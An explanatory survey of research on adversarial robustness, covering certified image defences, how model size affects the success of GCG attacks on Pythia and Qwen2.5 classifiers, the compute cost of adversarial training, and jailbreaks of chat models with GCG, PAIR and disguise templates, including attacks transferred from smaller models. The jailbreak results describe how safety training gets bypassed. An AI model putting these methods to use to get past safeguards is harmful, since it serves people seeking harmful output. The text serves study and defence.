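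Mangal and colleagues accept that few practitioners use certified defences and that real attackers don't respect norm limits, but argue that resistance to tiny changes is a minimum requirement for any model in a security-critical system. Nobody can formally define "looks the same to a person", and using a second neural network to judge similarity would give the attacker another network to fool. Norm limits are precise enough for a proof, and some of the methods carry over to other changes, for example by limiting the angle of a rotation instead of the change to each pixel. This is a good argument for rejecting a model that fails at a small radius, but a model that passes could still be easy to fool in other ways.

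They reply that provable robustness need not reduce accuracy. If images with different labels are always at least 2ε apart, as they appear to be in standard datasets, then some function classifies every image correctly and has a Lipschitz constant low enough to prove it robust within ε. But such a function might need a very large network, and training might not find it. LipNeXt's results on CIFAR-10 support their optimism, but its results on ImageNet are still far from what such a function would achieve.

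Mangal and colleagues also propose using certificates after deployment. A system can check each input as it arrives and refuse to answer, or refer the input to a person, if the network can't certify its answer. Any answer the system gives must match the network's answer for the original input, provided the attacker stayed within the radius. An attacker can still force refusals or referrals by pushing inputs to where the check fails. Refusals would also be common without an attack. At a radius of 1, the largest LipNeXt gives a correct and certified answer for fewer than a quarter of ImageNet photographs.

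## Are larger language models harder to attack?

Among undefended language models of the same family, larger ones are often harder to attack, but on some tasks size makes no difference or helps the attacker. The main evidence is *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* by Nikolaus Howe and colleagues, who attacked models whose parameter counts span a factor of about 1,500.

Most of the models Howe and colleagues tested belong to Pythia, a family built for research. Its developers trained every size on the same 300 billion tokens of text, so the effect of size isn't confused with the effect of different data. The other models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, belong to Qwen2.5, a more capable family trained on up to 18 trillion tokens.

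A language model normally outputs a probability for every possible next token. Howe and colleagues replaced that output layer with one that chooses between two classes, which left the Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. They then trained each model on 20,000 labelled examples of one task. There were six tasks:

- Spam: is this email spam?
- IMDB: is this film review positive?
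- Helpful: in which of two conversations is the assistant more helpful?
- Harmless: in which of two conversations is the assistant more harmless?
- PasswordMatch: are these two passwords the same?
- WordLength: which of these two words is longer?

Classification makes it easy to tell whether an attack worked. Even the smallest Pythia model does well on most of these tasks, classifying 98 percent of emails correctly, compared with 99 percent for the largest model.

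The white-box attack was GCG, which uses gradients to choose promising token swaps. It added ten tokens to the end of each text and optimised them for that text alone.

### Size without a defence

On film reviews, larger Pythia models were much harder to attack. Ten iterations of GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20 percent of the time against the largest. On spam, the same attack succeeded more often against the model with 6.7 billion parameters than against the one with 124 million. On WordLength, larger models were no harder to attack than smaller ones.

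One possible reason for the difference is that larger models are better at classifying film reviews. Clean accuracy on that task rose from 86 percent for the smallest Pythia model to 95.5 percent for the largest, while spam detection left little room for improvement. The attack success rate counts only reviews that a model classified correctly before the attack, but a more accurate model probably also classifies those reviews by a wider margin.

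Results for Qwen2.5 were similarly mixed. Larger models seemed harder to attack on IMDB and Harmless but not on Spam, and the result on Helpful was unclear. Robustness also varied less with size than in Pythia. Howe and colleagues attribute this partly to the narrower range of sizes and suspect that Qwen2.5's very large training set also contributed.

Howe and colleagues ran these attacks for only ten iterations on three of the tasks and two iterations on the others, so that success rates wouldn't all be close to 0 or 100 percent. The model sizes might rank differently under a longer search.

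The seventh task used the chat versions of Qwen2.5, which can refuse a request. The attacker tried to get the models to answer harmful questions, and another language model judged whether the attack had succeeded. On this task, attack success fell steadily as model size grew. Howe and colleagues think this is because the chat models had received safety training and the classifiers had not. The comparison between sizes is uneven, though, because it covers only the questions each model refused before the attack. The smallest model refused 56 percent of the harmful questions and the largest 98 percent, so the two were tested on different sets of questions.

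### What an attack costs

Longer attacks succeeded more often against every model, and the improvement was smooth enough to fit a simple formula. If ρ is the attack success rate and κ the attack compute, then

ρ / (1 − ρ) = 10^b × κ^a

The left-hand side is the odds of success, and a and b are fitted separately for each model. The exponent a measures how much the attacker gains from extra compute. Suppose an attack succeeds 10 percent of the time, or odds of 1 to 9. If a is 0.5, using 100 times the compute multiplies the odds by 10 and raises the success rate to 53 percent. If a is 0.25, the same increase raises it only to 26 percent.

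Larger Pythia and Qwen2.5 models always took more floating-point operations (FLOPs) to attack than smaller ones in the same family, because the attacker has to run the model at every iteration. The number of iterations needed to fool a model increased with size for Pythia but stayed about the same for Qwen2.5.

Running a model takes about 2 FLOPs per parameter for each token, and computing a gradient takes about 6, including the forward pass. An iteration of this version of GCG computes one gradient and tries 128 candidate texts. For an email of 200 tokens, that comes to

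(6 + 128 × 2) × 200 = 52,400 FLOPs per parameter

or about 4 × 10^11 FLOPs for the smallest Pythia model and 6 × 10^14 for the largest. The second figure is 1,500 times the first, but a modern AI chip still gets through it in a second or two.

To compare sizes fairly, Howe and colleagues divide attack compute by the compute used to pretrain the model on general text. At the usual 6 FLOPs per parameter per token, pretraining each Pythia model took about 1.8 × 10^12 FLOPs per parameter. An attack iteration on the 200-token email therefore uses about 3 × 10^-8 of pretraining compute at every size, so comparing Pythia models at the same share of pretraining compute means comparing them after the same number of iterations. For Qwen2.5, the shares are rougher estimates because its developers haven't published how many tokens each size was pretrained on.

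By this measure, larger models were usually harder to attack, and extra compute usually helped the attacker less against them. But on PasswordMatch and WordLength, model size hardly affected how much extra compute helped GCG. On Spam, extra compute helped a black-box attack called BEAST more against larger Pythia models than against smaller ones.

### Fewer rounds, more compute

Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers to resist GCG. In each round, they attacked 200 training texts, added the results to a growing pool, and trained the model on 1,000 texts drawn from the pool and the clean data. They made the attacks stronger during training by increasing the number of iterations from 8 to 64.

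The defence worked at every model size. On several tasks, five rounds cut attack success from above 90 percent to below 20 percent, and further rounds brought it below 5 percent. Accuracy on clean texts usually stayed the same or improved, whereas most adversarial training on images lowers accuracy on clean images.

Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but more FLOPs in total, because each round on a large model requires much more compute. The defence improved models of all sizes at about the same rate, so a large model that began with an advantage kept it but didn't extend it.

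Adversarial training is more useful if it also protects models against attacks they weren't trained on. Models of every size trained on GCG also resisted BEAST, a weaker attack, and size made no difference to how well the protection transferred. Training on random tokens helped small models more than large ones against GCG, whose success rate against small models fell from above 95 percent to below 75 percent. Howe and colleagues suspect that small models can improve from such a low starting point by learning something simple, such as ignoring strange text at the end of an input, and that large models had already learned it.

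After training on attacks at the end of the text, larger models kept most of their robustness when the attacker's tokens appeared 90 percent of the way through instead. Small models improved more slowly on this test, and some stopped improving. When the tokens came at the very beginning, this training didn't reliably protect models of any size. Howe and colleagues ran that last test on only one training run per model because it took a lot of compute, but the failure at every size suggests that what the models had learned still depended on where the attack appeared.

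### Attackers against defenders

To see whether attackers or defenders gain when both get more compute, Howe and colleagues plotted the compute used for adversarial training against the compute an attacker then needs, per text, to succeed 2 percent of the time. Both axes are logarithmic, so a slope of 1 means that doubling the defence compute also doubles the compute an attack needs, and neither side gains when both double theirs.

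The slope was below 1 for every Pythia size. If the slope is 0.5, for example, a defender who quadruples her compute only doubles the compute an attacker needs to keep the same success rate. An attacker who also quadruples his compute then has twice what he needs, so his success rate rises. The slopes were even worse for the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training.

The slope compares how fast compute grows for the attacker and the defender. It doesn't show which side uses more in total, because the defender runs adversarial training once, while the attacker has to run a new attack for each text. An attacker who needs a single success is therefore in a much better position than one who has to get thousands of emails past a filter.

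Howe and colleagues also found that, for a given amount of defence compute, attacking a larger model took more compute. This is why they think the defender could eventually gain the advantage, even though at any fixed model size attack compute grows proportionally more slowly than defence compute. In an invented example, a small model given one unit of adversarial training takes one unit of compute to attack. Four units of training on the same model raise the attack compute to two units. If four units on a larger model raise it to eight, a defender who switches to that model has multiplied her own compute by four and the attacker's by eight.

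This would require the trend to continue beyond the model sizes tested. The comparison also leaves out most of the extra compute a larger model needs. Adversarial training took well under 1 percent of the compute used for pretraining, so a developer who enlarged a model purely for robustness would use far more compute on pretraining than on the defence. Running the model on every harmless email would also take more compute. The argument is stronger for developers who want the larger model for other reasons.

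Howe and colleagues also point out that GCG produces training examples slowly, and that a faster method, such as perturbing the model's internal signals directly, might change the slopes in the defender's favour.

### How fast the cost of defence grows

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) estimates how much more compute it takes to defend larger models, using data released by Howe and colleagues. Canale registered the method and decision rule in advance. The main analysis covers eight Pythia sizes, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, on the spam task, with two training runs for each size.

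Canale measured the total defence compute, including the search for attacked examples, until attack success under 128 iterations of GCG fell to 10 percent or less. It also had to stay there at the next check, and accuracy on clean emails had to remain within two points of its starting value. All 16 runs met these conditions. The compute needed grew as

N^0.60

where N is the parameter count, with a 95 percent interval for the exponent of 0.42 to 0.78. Ten times as many parameters therefore need about four times as much defence compute, or between 2.6 and 6 times at the ends of the interval.

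Larger models therefore need more compute for defence, but this compute grows more slowly than pretraining compute. Pythia's pretraining compute is proportional to N, so defence compute as a share of pretraining compute scales as N^0.60 / N, or N^-0.40. The share fell from about 0.3 percent for the smallest model to about 0.03 percent for the largest. Defence compute rose from roughly 4 × 10^16 to 1.4 × 10^18 FLOPs, or about 34 times as much for a model with 340 times as many parameters.

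The other tasks gave lower exponents:

| Task | Exponent | 95% interval | Defence compute for ten times the parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 0.60 | 0.42 to 0.78 | 4.0 times |
| WordLength | 0.49 | 0.19 to 0.78 | 3.1 times |
| PasswordMatch | 0.40 | 0.24 to 0.55 | 2.5 times |
| IMDB | 0.35 | 0.15 to 0.54 | 2.2 times |

On Spam, the estimate also stayed below 1 when Canale changed the target to 5 or 20 percent, used a weaker attack for testing, or left out any one model size.

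The biggest problem is that the training procedure changed with model size. To keep the total compute manageable, Howe and colleagues gave the smallest model 60 rounds of training and the largest ones five. The attacks grew from 8 iterations in the first round to 64 in the last, so by round five the smallest model trained against attacks of about 13 iterations and the largest against attacks of 64. Small models may have needed many rounds partly because their early rounds were so easy. That would inflate the compute needed to defend them and make the exponent too low.

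The four smallest models all trained for 60 rounds, so comparing only those avoids the problem. Their exponent is 0.25, but the interval runs from −0.37 to 0.87, too wide to settle the question. The effort an attack requires may also rise faster at larger sizes, although the evidence falls just short of the usual standard (p = 0.06). Extending the formula from 2.6 billion parameters to the hundreds of billions in some current models would therefore be risky.

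The exponent also depends on the defence. When the models trained on random tokens instead of GCG, none of them reached the target at any size. Their lowest attack success rates were between 15 and 35 percent, so no exponent could be fitted. Increasing model size reduces the compute a good defence needs relative to pretraining, but it doesn't make an ineffective defence work.

### Chat models and the cost of each step

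A chat model can comply with a harmful request in many ways, unlike a classifier with only two possible answers. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) measured how much compute it takes to get past the safety training of Qwen2.5 chat models in *Risk Under Pressure*. They used 200 harmful requests and compared GCG with two black-box attacks that need less compute. One disguises the request using ready-made templates, and the other, PAIR, has a second language model rewrite it repeatedly. Each attack could take up to ten steps.

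The table shows the average compute, in trillions of FLOPs, at which half of the requests had succeeded. The last two columns give the success rate after ten steps.

| Parameters | GCG, compute | PAIR, compute | Templates, compute | GCG, success | Templates, success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 | 99% | 99% |
| 3 billion | 173.7 | 33.9 | 13.4 | 81% | 98% |
| 7 billion | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 | 73% | 94% |

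The compute needed for GCG rose 20-fold from the smallest model to the largest, while the compute needed for the template attack rose only 2.8-fold. An attacker who could use either would choose templates against the largest model, since they needed less compute and succeeded more often.

Much of the 20-fold increase arises because each GCG step takes more compute on a larger model, not because larger models resist better. From 3 to 7 billion parameters, the compute needed rose by a factor of 2.3, about what the extra compute per step would produce on its own. GCG's lower success rate on the larger models after ten steps is better evidence that they resisted it. But ten steps is a short attack, and a longer one might narrow the gap.

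An attacker can also use less compute by optimising her attack on a smaller model and then using it on the larger one. Ehghaghi and colleagues optimised GCG attacks on the Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters, and 15 percent of them succeeded against Qwen3-8B, a newer model with 8 billion.

Training had a large effect on vulnerability at a fixed model size. Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, has public versions from several stages of training. GCG reached a 50 percent success rate after 59 trillion FLOPs on the version that had only been pretrained, but it did not reach 50 percent within ten steps on the version further trained on example conversations. Two later stages made the model easier to attack again. GCG reached 50 percent after 521 trillion FLOPs once the model had been trained on people's preferences, and after 504 trillion once it had also been trained on tasks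 with checkable answers.

Safety training can make a model more vulnerable to GCG. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with a version given extra safety training on harmful requests in ordinary language. The extra training reduced PAIR's success rate from 98 to 75 percent but raised GCG's from 36 to 67 percent. The researchers suggest that GCG's strings of odd tokens are unlike what the model saw in safety training.

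*The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that GCG succeeds less often against larger models. It attributes this to the more complicated shape of a larger model's loss, which makes good attacks harder to find. If so, a better attack could remove some of the apparent robustness. The study also found much higher success rates when replies were judged by their opening words than when GPT-4o read them. A model may begin as if to comply and then produce nothing harmful, so the measured success rate can depend on the judge as well as the attack.

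The trend may also not hold for larger models. Canale cites results from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests and attacks, which showed no relation between size and robustness within model families from 7 to 70 billion parameters.

### Search engines

Text retrieval is a separate test of whether a model's size predictably affects how easy it is to attack. A dense retrieval model turns the query and each document into lists of numbers, then ranks the documents by how well their lists match the query's, much as the DINOv2 system ranked photographs. Someone who wants a page to rank higher can attack the model by replacing important words on the page with synonyms.

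In *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval*, Liu, de Rijke and colleagues (2025) tested models based on BERT, an older kind of language model, with about 0.5 million to more than 80 million parameters, not counting the table that converts tokens into numbers. For each of 1,000 queries, they used synonym swaps to promote nine documents that had ranked between 100th and 1,000th. They then measured how well each model could still pick out the right document.

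Larger undefended models generally did better, but the results fluctuated too much to fit a formula. After adversarial training, they followed one fairly closely:

loss under attack = (694,000 / N)^1.14 + 0.22

The formula accounts for 91 percent of the variation in loss between sizes, compared with 99.9 percent for the corresponding formula on clean documents. It gives a loss of 0.88 for one million parameters, 0.27 for ten million and 0.22 for 80 million. Most of the improvement therefore comes by ten million parameters, and the loss at 80 million is almost as low as the formula predicts for a model of unlimited size.

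Liu and colleagues suggest that an undefended model behaves erratically under attack because it was never trained on anything similar, and that adversarial training makes its behaviour more consistent. The Pythia classifiers showed a similar contrast between undefended and adversarially trained models. Because the two studies used different tasks, attacks and kinds of model, the contrast is less likely to be specific to either one.

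### Longer reasoning

A developer can also use more compute on each answer without adding parameters, by letting the model write out intermediate steps before it replies. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) found that longer reasoning made OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini harder to attack on tasks with a clear right answer, but not on requests whose harmfulness was debatable. Longer reasoning usually helped even against a white-box attacker who optimised the numerical vectors that the model reads in place of words, though an attacker with enough unrestricted vectors still succeeded almost every time. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) argues that extra compute helps mainly when training has already made a model robust. The researchers used PGD to attack models that read images, and increased compute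 by repeating a protective instruction in the prompt. Five copies of the instruction raised the average number of steps to a successful attack from 25 to 63 for an adversarially trained model, but only from 6.2 to 7.4 for an undefended one. Even undefended models with 72 and 90 billion parameters got no statistically significant benefit from step-by-step reasoning in a test with images attacked in advance. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found that long reasoning can also help an attacker who can read it. When one 14-billion-parameter model's reasoning limit was raised from 100 to 16,000 tokens, the share of attacks that left no malicious text in its reasoning fell from about 90 percent to below 20 percent.
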